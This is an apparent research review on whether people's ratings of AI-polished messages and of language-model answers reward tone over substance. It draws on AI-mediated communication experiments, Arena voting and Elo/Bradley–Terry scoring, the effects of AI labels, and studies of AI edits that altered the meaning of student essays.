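# Do people's ratings of AI-polished messages reward tone over substance? Evidence from AI-mediated communication and from human evaluation of language models

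## What recipients' ratings and human evaluation of models each measure

Researchers who study messages drafted or edited by AI usually ask readers to rate the messages, or their senders, on qualities such as politeness, warmth, empathy and trust. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect similar judgements of their models' answers and use them to rank and train the models. In both cases, the judgements may reflect how the text sounds, what it says, or both.

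An invented email shows why the mixture matters. A manager types:

> The budget figures in your draft don't match the ledger. I need a corrected version by noon on Thursday, because the auditors get it at two. Leave section 4 as it is.

The manager asks a writing tool to make this friendlier, and sends what comes back:

> Thank you for all your work on this draft! A few of the budget figures don't quite match the ledger. When you have a moment, I'd be grateful for a corrected version.

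The colleague who receives the second email can notice the thanks and the softer request. A careful colleague might wonder when the correction is due, although "whenever you have a moment" seems to mean there is no deadline. The email contains no hint of the auditors or section 4, so the colleague can't tell that they were left out.

Tone here means how polite, warm, confident and polished a text sounds. Substance means the facts, requests, qualifications and position in the text, and whether they are correct. The source text is the text before the tool edited it, in this case the manager's first version. Content retention is the share of the source text's substance that remains after the edit. The source text contains five items (the mismatch, the request, the deadline, the reason for it and the instruction about section 4), and two remain, so retention is 40%. This percentage is rough because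 it gives a deadline the same weight as a reason, another reader might divide the email into four items or seven, and it leaves out additions, such as the claim that only "a few" figures are wrong.

### How researchers rate messages and their senders

The field that studies such emails takes its name and definition from Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They define AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to pursue that person's goals. The definition covers everything from spelling correction to messages written entirely by a system. Hancock and colleagues sort cases by the size of the change, the medium, the goal (such as seeming trustworthy or funny), how much the system does unsupervised, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver.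 The manager's email is a moderate text edit made for the sender to sound friendlier. They also observe that senders commonly do not disclose the AI's role, and that recipients presumably take the words to be the sender's own.

Most of the usual rating scales concern the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, showed participants a message from a fictional friend called John and had them rate John from 1 to 7 on eight adjectives. Kind, likeable, warm and trustworthy counted towards his warmth; assertive, competitive, cold and unfriendly counted against it. Five further adjectives, "competent" and "skillful" among them, gave a separate competence score. Khadpe and colleagues stress that a judgement of character is an inference about the sender and can part company with the reader's opinion of the message. A friend's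 hasty, typo-filled text may be annoying to read and leave the friend's reputation untouched. The split can run the other way at work. Anthony Coman, co-author of a survey of 1,100 professionals, described "a tension between perceptions of message quality and perceptions of the sender" in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

Trust scales look much the same. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, asked readers whether the sender of an email or post seemed dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy. They also asked how likely readers would be to use the information when forming an opinion on the issue, which comes closer to substance. They call this measure "knowledge uptake", but state that it records willingness to rely on a text, not what the reader learned.

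Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, measured trust with money as well as ratings. Each participant read a message from a stranger and chose how many of ten points, worth ten cents each, to give the stranger. The experimenters tripled the points given, and the stranger decided how many to return. Participants also rated their trust from 0 to 100. Risking money is better evidence of trust than a rating, but it still shows trust in whatever the message conveyed, and the study did not assess whether the content justified that trust. Messages written with AI help had a warmer emotional tone and fewer number words than messages written alone, which might mean they contained fewer specifics. The comparison cannot show that AI help removed specifics, because different people wrote the two sets and there was no source text to compare them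 with.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) measured cooperation by having pairs of strangers chat about a policy issue, then asking how far each agreed with statements such as "we often criticize each other". Each person also rated how well adjectives like "kindhearted" and "outgoing" described their partner, which gave scores for affiliation and dominance. Empathy ratings are most common in medicine and usually use a five-point scale. One study in the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* had clinicians score answers to 195 patients' questions from an online forum, and counted a score of 4 or more as empathetic. The clinicians were raters, people who score or compare texts whether or not the texts were addressed to them, while the recipients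 would have been the patients who asked the questions.

A participant could answer all these questions without being able to say what the message asked for. Adding a question about clarity or competence might not fix this, because people's impression of one quality tends to influence how they rate another, which psychologists call the halo effect. The colleague who likes the tone of the manager's email may well call it clear too, and it is clearly written, even though it makes the wrong request.

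### How people evaluate language models

Someone evaluating a model's answer can give it an absolute score, such as 4 out of 5 or "acceptable", or compare it with a second answer and pick the better one. Both methods usually produce a preference score, which is a single overall verdict.

The best-known source of pairwise judgments is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena reports more than 82 million votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large and varied crowd to apply one grading standard.

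Later data support them on that point. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, and found that voters became harder to satisfy but still ranked the models the same way. Besides choosing a winner or a tie, voters could call both answers bad, which is in effect an absolute judgment. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

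Pairwise comparisons are more stable over time than absolute scores, but that does not make them a better measure of substance or less sensitive to tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges, told to consider only how well an answer followed its prompt. When one answer was made more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the judges' pairwise choices flipped far more often than their absolute scores. This result does not establish whether human raters show the same gap between the two formats.

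To turn many comparisons into a ranking, evaluators borrowed a method from chess. The Elo system gives each player, here each model, a rating R. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, set out the version in use for language models. The expected score of model A against model B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives 0.64. After each comparison A's rating moves by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is the score A actually got and K sets the step size. With K at 32, the value Wu and Aji use, a win between equals adds 16 points. For a sense of scale, the two models at the top of Arena's overall list in late November 2026 stood at 1527 and 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's weekly summary. A lead of seven points corresponds to an expected score of 0.51,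 barely better than a coin toss.

Elo ratings depend somewhat on the order in which the comparisons arrive. Chiang and colleagues therefore moved Arena to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. It gives each model a coefficient s, and the probability that voters prefer A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

This is the logistic function, the same curve Elo uses on a different scale. Multiplying an Elo rating by ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058, converts it to this scale. In both formulas, the prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the ratings don't measure whether any of the answers were good. They also don't show why voters chose as they did.

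Developers also use such votes to train models. In training on human feedback, a developer collects people's choices between pairs of answers and fits a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers get higher scores. The calculation doesn't include people's reasons for their choices, so if they tend to pick the friendlier of two answers and overlook a mistake in it, the adjustment favours friendly answers even when they contain mistakes. LMArena, as Arena was known for a time, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but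 preferences can influence models through this kind of training.

### A small model of one rating

Chen and colleagues describe a vote in terms of the quality the voter perceives in each answer and the threshold an answer must reach. If both answers fall short, the voter calls both bad; otherwise the voter picks the one that seems better. Perceived quality depends partly on how closely the voter reads, since closer reading reveals more flaws in the same answer. The same reasoning applies to an edited email, as the following arithmetic illustrates. The weights are invented, so the results are not estimates of anything.

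Suppose a reader's rating changes, from the source text to the edited version, by

change in rating = a × (gain in tone) − b × d × L

Here L is the number of content items the edit lost, and d is the share of those losses the rater notices. The weight a is how much one unit of better tone adds to the rating, and b is how much each noticed loss subtracts. Let a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and the gain in tone be 1. The manager's email lost three items, so L = 3.

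A rater who notices every loss lowers the rating by 0.2, since 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 × 3 = −0.2. If raters notice a fifth of the losses on average, the rating rises by 0.28. A colleague who notices only the missing deadline, one of the three losses, still raises the rating by 0.2. With these weights, the edit scores higher than the original as long as raters notice fewer than two thirds of the losses.

A researcher who sees only the rise of 0.28 cannot tell how much the tone improved or how much content was lost. Three losses, mostly unnoticed, would produce that result. So would an edit that lost nothing and improved the tone by 0.7 (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28), or one that improved the tone by 1.2 with one loss that everybody noticed (0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28). In practice, a, b and d are unknown as well. More raters would make the estimate of 0.28 more precise but would not show which of the three explanations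 is correct.

A vote share from pairwise voting is just as ambiguous as a change in rating. If we treat the change in rating as a gap between two Bradley–Terry coefficients, a rise of 0.28 means that 57% of raters prefer the edited email, and a fall of 0.2 means that 45% do.

To learn more, a researcher needs information beyond the overall score, such as a count of what the message lost from the source text, a test of what readers understood, or an experiment that varies tone and content independently. Another option is to collect separate ratings, which Wu and Aji recommend over a single merged measure, but tone can still affect the content rating through the halo effect. The value of d may also fall as the tone improves, rather than staying fixed for each rater, and experiments on model answers have found that assertive wording hides errors.

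### Where a message and a model's answer part ways

The two kinds of text differ in some respects that the formula ignores. Hancock and colleagues exclude assistants such as Siri and Alexa from AI-mediated communication because these do not represent another person. A message has a sender who meant something by it. The manager wanted the draft by noon on Thursday, and judged against that intention, the polished email is defective even though every sentence in it is polite and grammatical. A chatbot's answer usually has no such sender, so raters judge its substance against the facts if the question was factual, or against the prompt if the task was to follow instructions.

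Arena voters and message recipients therefore miss errors for different reasons. An Arena voter wrote the prompt, knows what it asked for and could look up a doubtful claim, so a voter who misses an error does so for lack of time, attention or expertise. The manager's colleague could read the email ten times and never find section 4, because only the manager has seen the source text. For messages, then, careful reading can raise d only up to a limit. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a report is an intermediate case, because they have the report and can check the summary against it.

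Recipients' ratings can also reflect their beliefs about the sender. In the chats Hohenstein and colleagues studied, people's guesses about how often their partner had used AI-suggested replies correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), and the more use they suspected, the less cooperative they rated the partner. Arena voters know from the start that both answers come from machines, and they don't see the models' names until after they vote. A low rating for an AI-polished message may therefore reflect suspicion about the sender, which has no close counterpart when people compare two chatbots.

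A positive value of *a* need not be a defect, because tone matters in communication too. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, ran political discussions among 711 people who could move freely between chat groups. AI suggestions that took the other members' views into account made the conversations more positive, and the groups became less divided by opinion. They also describe earlier work by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model rephrased political messages to be more polite and more validating. Partners rated those conversations more highly, and the participants' policy positions did not systematically shift. Unchanged positions don't prove that each message kept its content, but the better ratings did reflect something the partners valued. The manager's colleague might likewise prefer to be thanked, and might do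 the corrections more willingly. An edit that added the thanks and kept "by noon on Thursday" would have deserved its higher rating.

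## Experiments in which recipients rate AI-assisted messages and their senders

In the manager's email, one edit softened the request and dropped the deadline, so the colleague's rating would reflect both changes. Experimenters can separate some of these influences by controlling who gets AI help and what recipients know about it. The most detailed evidence from live conversation comes from Hohenstein and colleagues, who studied smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests and a user sends with one tap. They released a preprint in 2021 and a revised version in 2023 that weakened one of the main findings.

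### Smart replies in live chats

For their first experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues recruited 438 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and put them in 219 pairs to chat by text. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes Mechanical Turk could make to handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show them smart replies generated by Google's software. Participants did not know whether their partner had smart replies or which of their partner's messages were smart replies.

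People who had smart replies were free to ignore them, which complicates the analysis. Those who tapped a lot of suggestions might have been friendlier than the rest, or lazier, before the chat began, so comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading. Hohenstein and colleagues used instrumental-variable estimation, a method that relies only on the differences in use that random assignment produced. In its simplest form,

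effect of use = (effect of the partner's access on the rating) ÷ (effect of the partner's access on the partner's use)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to smart replies raises their share of a partner's messages from 0 to 0.2, and that partners with access get ratings 3 points higher on average. If the 3 points came entirely from the extra smart replies, the effect of use is 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 points, which is the predicted gain for a partner who goes from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies.

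The estimated gains from switching from no smart replies to only smart replies were 15.66 points for cooperation and 21.79 for affiliation, both statistically significant. Smart replies made up only 14.3% of messages on average, so a complete switch is far from what most people did. A more realistic rise of ten percentage points corresponds to gains of 1.6 points for cooperation and 2.2 for affiliation. Adjectives such as "gentle" and "outgoing" raise the affiliation score, and "sly" lowers it. Under the formula in Hohenstein and colleagues' preprint, the score can range from about −14.5 to 14.5, so a gain of 2.2 points is modest.

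The method assumes that a partner's access to smart replies affects ratings only through the smart replies the partner sends. This is plausible because participants did not know whether their partner had access, and because access did not significantly change the sentiment of the messages people typed themselves. However, people with access rated their partners as less dominant, and may therefore have written to them differently in ways a sentiment score would miss. This could account for some of the gain.

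Even if the assumption holds, the estimate includes every effect of smart replies. People who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute, so their partners may have liked the quick responses as much as the wording.

Suspected use showed the opposite pattern. After the chat, participants read a definition of smart replies and guessed how often their partner had used them. Greater suspicion went with lower ratings of affiliation and higher ratings of dominance, as well as the lower cooperation ratings mentioned in the previous section, even after Hohenstein and colleagues controlled for actual use. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use, which accounts for about 5% of its variation, so most of this penalty fell on people who were wrongly suspected. It may not be a penalty for suspected use, since a curt partner could both earn a low rating and seem machine-like. Hohenstein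 and colleagues describe the result as correlational.

Each pair also finished with a list of three proposals, which an outside judge could have scored for quality. Hohenstein and colleagues measured cooperation, affiliation, dominance, suspected use, speed and sentiment, but not the quality of the list. A pair that got on well and settled for three useless proposals would therefore count as a success. They also excluded six pairs in which smart replies made up more than three quarters of the messages, because they judged that these people had not had a meaningful conversation. This rule is sensible for studying conversation, but it removes the chats in which the substance had probably suffered most.

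The second experiment varied the tone of the smart replies suggested to pairs of participants (299 pairs in the preprint, 291 in the published version). Some pairs got Google's smart replies, some got only positive ones ("I can't agree more"), some only negative ones ("No you are not"), and some none. A program scored the sentiment of each conversation from −1 to 1. Conversations with positive or Google suggestions were more positive than those with negative suggestions. When Hohenstein and colleagues removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, so the suggestions changed the tone mainly because participants sent them.

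The preprint also stated that positive suggestions and Google's suggestions made conversations more positive than no suggestions did. The published version reports no significant difference between Google's suggestions and none (p = 0.58). It reports that both Google's suggestions and the positive ones led to a higher "affect" score, but that score adds positive and negative emotion words together, so a higher score means that people used more emotional language, not necessarily more positive language.

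This weakens the obvious explanation for the higher ratings in the first experiment, that Google's smart replies made people sound nicer. Access to the replies made people's messages more positive there, but only by 0.026 on the scale from −1 to 1. The second experiment measured sentiment but did not ask participants to rate each other, so neither experiment tested every step from a warmer suggestion to a better rating.

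### Experiments with outcomes besides ratings

A referential task, in which one person describes something and the other has to pick it out, comes closer to testing substance because the choice is right or wrong. In the 2023 talk *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman describes a 2021 experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues that used such a task. Thirty-five pairs chatted in Google Hangouts in a laboratory, with or without its smart replies, and the pairs with smart replies used more positive language. Accuracy would be more informative about substance, but 35 pairs are too few to measure it well. If half of them had smart replies, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it was about one standard deviation or more, so smart replies could make descriptions noticeably worse without the experiment detecting it.

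Trust games have far larger samples and use real money. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* appears to be an earlier account of the trust-game research described in the previous section, and covers two online studies with 1,637 participants. AI assistance had little or no effect on how much recipients trusted a message, even when they knew about the assistance. Writers with an assistant finished sooner, so they gained more trust relative to their writing time.

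The average may be close to zero because the warmer tone of the AI-assisted messages gained about as much trust as any missing specifics lost, or because recipients did not care much about either.

Unlike ratings of a sender's sincerity alone, a trust game can show whether trust was deserved, because the sender later decides how much money to return. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues let some participants write freely and gave others the option of sending a ChatGPT-generated promise instead. People made promises more often when they could choose a ready-made one, and an AI-generated promise inspired less trust than one a person had written. Overall, trust in promises was the same with AI as without it. A promise is part of a message's substance, and experimenters can compare it with what the sender did next.

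*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) comes closest to the case of the manager's email, because it includes both the original and the revised messages. In two experiments, 1,532 people imagined haggling with a repair shop over a bicycle and wrote the shop one sentence about its offers so far. An assistant then advised them to sound either friendlier, to make a good impression, or more assertive, to get a better offer. Some of the advice took the original message's tone into account, and some was a fixed instruction. Just under half of the participants chose to revise, and they did the rewriting themselves.

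Another 408 people read the messages from the shop's side, with no hint that AI might have been involved. Each rated ten messages on nine-point scales, and different people rated the original and revised versions of a message. Agreement with "I would enjoy working with this customer" rose from about 3.8 to 4.6 after either kind of advice to be friendlier. This is good evidence that a change in wording can improve a recipient's impression of the sender when nobody mentions AI, but weaker evidence about AI's contribution, since the fixed instruction worked just as well.

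The advice to be assertive backfired. Recipients found the revised messages more negative, as intended, but their stated willingness to make concessions fell from 5.20 to 4.71 when the advice took account of the message, and from 5.16 to 4.19 when it did not. Earlier research found that anger can extract concessions in negotiations. Hagedorn and Klinger suggest that recipients with no real deal to lose may have reacted to the unpleasantness without thinking about what it implied for the negotiation. They did not observe actual concessions, so they could not confirm this explanation.

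It is also difficult to attribute these changes to tone because a customer who is told to be assertive may replace "that seems fair" with "I expect a lower price", which changes the position as well as the tone. Recipients might then concede less because the customer now wants more. Hagedorn and Klinger asked recipients about tone, impressions and concessions, but these ratings do not show whether a revision changed the demand. Comparing the messages in each pair would show this.

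The experiment by Argyle and colleagues on AI rephrasing in political chats measured participants' own views on gun policy, but not the positions expressed in their messages. Participants' views remained stable, which is useful evidence that the politer messages did not covertly persuade them. However, a rephrased message can still misstate its writer's view. Suppose someone types "I will never support a ban" and sends "I understand why a ban appeals to you, though I have some concerns". The writer may still oppose a ban just as strongly, and the reader's opinion may not change, even though the message has lost most of the writer's position. Detecting this requires comparing each rephrased message with its source text, as later studies of AI edits have done.

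### The same words with and without an AI label

In a label experiment, the words stay the same and only the stated involvement of AI changes, so any difference in ratings must come from what readers believe about how the message was written. Khadpe and colleagues used this design to find out why readers think less of people who use AI to write thanks or apologies. Readers might take AI use as a sign that the sender is cold, or they might learn less about the sender from a message written with help. Khadpe and colleagues favour the second explanation, and call a message diagnostic if it helps readers tell a warm person from a cold one.

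Their first experiment measured this directly. After reading a message from John, the fictional friend, 119 participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate that way, and how likely a cold person would be. With w for the first answer and c for the second, the score is

w / (w + c)

A score of 0.5 means the message does not help to tell warm people from cold ones. Someone who answers 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one gives the message a score of 0.8. When a line was added stating that AI had helped to write parts of the message, the score for an apology fell from 0.75 to 0.50. The score for a message blaming the reader rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although this change was not statistically significant on its own.

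In the second experiment, 280 other participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after one of four kinds of message. The averages were:

| Message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The drops in warmth for thanks and apologies are statistically significant, but the rises for brags and blame are not. Khadpe and colleagues summarise their results by saying that an AI label makes an accusation seem less cold, which is a stronger claim than the data support. With about 35 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for brags and from −0.4 to 0.6 for blame. These intervals allow for a small drop but exclude one as large as the drop for thanks, even though the ratings had plenty of room to fall. This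 is good evidence that the label does not lower warmth by the same amount for every message, but only suggestive evidence that it ever raises warmth.

John's average competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09 with the label, and the drop did not differ significantly between the four kinds of message. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, most people guessed that he had trouble finding the words. Of the 145 reasons the researchers counted, only 9 concerned bad character and 11 concerned laziness. A label therefore seems to lower ratings of a sender's competence whatever the message, and ratings of warmth mainly when the message is warm.

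GPT-4 wrote all of these messages, including the unlabelled ones. In the story, John wrote the unlabelled apology himself, and participants gave him a warmth rating of 5.83. A sender can therefore get a high warmth rating for a language model's sentences when readers believe the sender wrote them. Recipients of an unlabelled AI-polished message may give the sender credit in the same way.

Other label experiments had similar results for warm messages. Naaman describes three 2019 experiments by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Readers who believed that some of the profiles came from AI rated the ones they suspected as less trustworthy, even without a label. *Will AI Console Me When I Lose My Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys with interviews and found that people trusted the writers of emails less after learning that AI had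 been involved.

Recipients' ratings also seem to depend on how much the sender used AI. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 full-time professionals in the United States about supervisors who use AI to write to their staff. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reported in 2025 that more than 80% considered supervisors sincere when they had used AI only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when they had used it a lot. Respondents accepted AI for meeting reminders but disliked it for praise. One said that when a boss couldn't be bothered to write the praise personally, everything in the message felt disingenuous. This fits the idea that readers treat warm words as evidence of effort and feeling. Heavier AI use would normally change the wording too, so the gap measures the effect of a label only to the extent that people judged the same wording at both levels of use.

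Most real messages have no label, so recipients have to guess whether AI helped write them. In experiments that Naaman also describes, 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written online profiles. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and there is little reason to expect newer models to be easier to spot. Participants tended to take first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human author.

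Many recipients may also be suspicious before they read a message. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, showed 765 Americans examples of AI tools for text, voice and video. Participants who were asked how likely they were to use such tools themselves gave an average of 40 out of 100, while those who were asked about other people gave an average of 71.

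A friendly, personal message can therefore raise ratings in two ways, by pleasing the recipient and by making the recipient less likely to suspect AI. The second effect could reverse if the message is too friendly. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports University of Michigan research in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more often than that of negative ones. If people read their email the same way, a writing tool that makes every message cheerful might eventually lower the ratings it was meant to improve.

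### How much of a rating concerns the sender

The formula in the previous section explained a change in rating by the gain in tone and the losses of content that raters notice. Label experiments show that it needs a third term:

change in rating = a × (gain in tone) − b × d × L − k × (gain in suspicion)

The letter k stands for how much the rating falls as the reader becomes more convinced that AI was involved. In a label experiment, the gain in tone and the losses L are zero, so only the last term remains. Adding a label lowers the rating by 1.08 points for John's apology but does not measurably lower it for brags and blame. This means k is not a constant but depends on how warm the message is.

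Labelling an apology as involving AI lowered warmth ratings by 18% of the scale's range. In the bicycle negotiation, friendlier wording raised ratings of the customer by about 11% of the range. The situations and questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but learning that AI was used could plausibly cancel the whole benefit of a better tone. If so, the average rating in a field study where some recipients suspect AI and others don't would be a poor measure of either tone or content.

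Readers who think less of a sender for using AI may still accept the message and act on it. Khadpe and colleagues cite experiments by Aydin and Malle and by Gallegos and colleagues in which an argument was equally persuasive whether readers thought a person or an AI had written it, but Aydin and Malle's readers trusted the AI less as a source.

A label can also affect how much of a message's substance readers take in. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Those who learned at the outset that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less information. If readers skim text that they believe a machine wrote, disclosure lowers both the rating and d, the share of lost or faulty content that they notice. These messages came from institutions, and people may read a note from a friend more attentively, labeled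 or not. Studies of disclosure in replies to patients, which fall between these two cases, come later.

### When the text has no sender

People who compare two unnamed models know that a machine wrote both answers. If that knowledge lowers the perceived quality of each answer by the same amount, the Bradley–Terry prediction stays the same, because it depends only on the difference in quality between the two. So the penalty for AI authorship, which can dominate a recipient's rating of a message, has little effect on a vote between two models. It would still lower absolute scores and count against a model when raters compare its answer with one they know a person wrote. A weaker form of the penalty might also return if voters think they recognise a model from its style and have opinions about the company behind it.

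Recipients may still prefer warm wording when they know AI was involved, but the table above suggests that the preference is much weaker. Without labels, John's warmth rating averaged 5.71 for the thanks and the apology and 4.08 for the brag and the blame, a gap of 1.63 points. With labels, the averages were 4.76 and 4.27, a gap of 0.49, or roughly 30% of the unlabelled gap. In the experiment on diagnosticity, the labelled apology and the labelled blaming message both scored 0.50, so there was no gap.

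Those participants were judging John, whom they could still imagine choosing to apologise. An Arena voter has no comparable person to judge. If the friendlier of two answers wins, the voter may have found it more pleasant to read, mistaken its friendliness for helpfulness, or formed an impression of the model as if it were a person. Label experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they never vary the words. To do so, an experimenter has to change an answer's tone without changing its facts, or the reverse.

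## Comparisons of texts before and after AI editing

It matters much more that ratings respond to tone if AI editing also removes some of a message's substance, because readers may not notice the loss. Researchers can check for such losses without collecting ratings, by comparing source texts with their edited versions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) made one of the most detailed comparisons in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, and concluded that language models change the meaning of people's writing even when told only to correct the grammar.

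### The same essays, revised by students and by models

In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars for an earlier project, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three small commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with and without the expert's comments. They could then compare each AI revision with the student's own.

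The models received five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The researchers measured the changes by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The further a revision's embedding lies from the draft's, the larger the "semantic shift".

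As measured by the embedding model MiniLM, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini produced shifts of 0.039 and 0.051. Minimal edits made with the expert's comments produced much larger shifts of 0.225 for Claude, 0.312 for Gemini and 0.294 for GPT-5 mini. Expanding the essay, which adds material by design, produced shifts of 0.199 for Claude, 0.354 for Gemini and 0.383 for GPT-5 mini. The minimal edits therefore produced nearly as large a shift as expansion for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, and a larger one for Claude.

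The instruction probably explains the large shifts. The main text says minimal edits make only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that rephrased every sentence was following the prompt. The shifts therefore show what happens when someone asks for a rewrite, and don't show that models ignore requests for a light edit.

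Grammar edits are a fairer test, although the expert's comments complicate them too. With a second embedding model, from Google, the shifts were 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments and about three times as large with them (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so models told to fix the grammar also received advice on improving the argument.

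### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

Even a small shift can hide a serious error. One student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The student argues that America is not ready because the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks. The edited passage keeps this conclusion but reverses the reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. That undermines the conclusion, because the new reason supports the opposite one, or neither if the benefits and drawbacks are equal.

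The edit also removed "perhaps", which makes the conclusion more certain. It added a condition, that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently, and a statement that the transition will last until production costs fall. None of these changes corrects the grammar.

GPT-5 mini made a subtler change to an essay that called self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help". Its grammar edit calls them only *likely* to be a hindrance *in the near term* and recommends continuing well-regulated tests, which the student had not proposed. Another student described a car full of friends that swerved into a tree on a slippery road. GPT-5 mini's general revision made the road icy and blamed the accident partly on impaired judgement and a lapse of attention. The student had mentioned alcohol and distraction only as things that can affect any driver.

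Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count across the 86 essays. The examples show that a grammar edit can change a writer's position, but not how often this happens.

### Three ways to measure what an edit kept

Embedding distance is quick to compute, even for thousands of texts. A common formula is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

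where u and v are the two embeddings. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction. Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that "Send it by noon on Thursday" is (1, 0) and "Kindly send it no later than midday on Thursday" is (0.8, 0.6). The distance is 0.2. "Send it by noon on Tuesday" differs from the original by one word, so its embedding might be (0.99, 0.14), at a distance of 0.01. The harmless edit then looks twenty times as large as the one that changes the deadline. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but they too respond to wording and formality as well as to facts.

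An entailment test checks whether one text must be true if the other is. "Method A is 20% better" entails "Method A is about 20% better", but the reverse fails because the second sentence could also be true at 19%. Testing in both directions distinguishes losses from additions. An edit has lost something if the edited text doesn't entail the source, as when adding "about" loses precision, and has added something if the source doesn't entail the edited text, as when "better" becomes "better and cheaper". The test suits statements better than requests, which are neither true nor false, and a failure in a long essay doesn't show how much changed.

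The third method is to divide the source text into content units and check whether the edited version keeps each one. It gave a retention of 40% for the manager's email. The passage that Claude edited has about five units: slowly introducing the cars would cause tension, the tension would linger, the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks, America isn't ready, and the "perhaps". Claude's version keeps the first and fourth, reverses the third and drops the fifth. The second is arguable, because Claude's version says that the transition lasts instead of the tension. Retention is 40% or 60%, depending on whether the second unit counts as kept, and additions need a separate count. This method is the most informative of the three, but it is slow, and protocols for human raters, discussed later, have to deal with such disagreements.

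### How far the conclusion depends on embeddings

An embedding distance combines changes of style and meaning in a single number. Suppose, as a simplification, that a change of style moves the embedding by s and a change of meaning moves it by m, at right angles to the first. The total distance is then √(s² + m²). This is about 0.32 if style moves the embedding by 0.3 and meaning by 0.1, or the reverse.

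When the student and GPT-5 mini each revised the essay about the car accident, the model changed more of the wording but less of the content. The student kept most sentences word for word, but added a firm thesis against popularising self-driving cars and new arguments about inattention and lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's minimal edit rephrased almost every sentence and kept almost every argument, although it added that the accident had "haunted" the student.

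Only students are entitled to change their own arguments, so the model's one invention may matter more than all the student's additions. But this also makes the students' revisions a poor baseline for preserving meaning, because they were trying to improve their essays and had not been asked to keep the content the same.

Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with both embedding models, but this agreement is weak evidence if both respond to style. They also compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. Most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the language models' minimal edits averaged 0.57 to 0.62 with the expert's comments. The language models replaced many more words than the students did, but that doesn't show whether the meaning changed.

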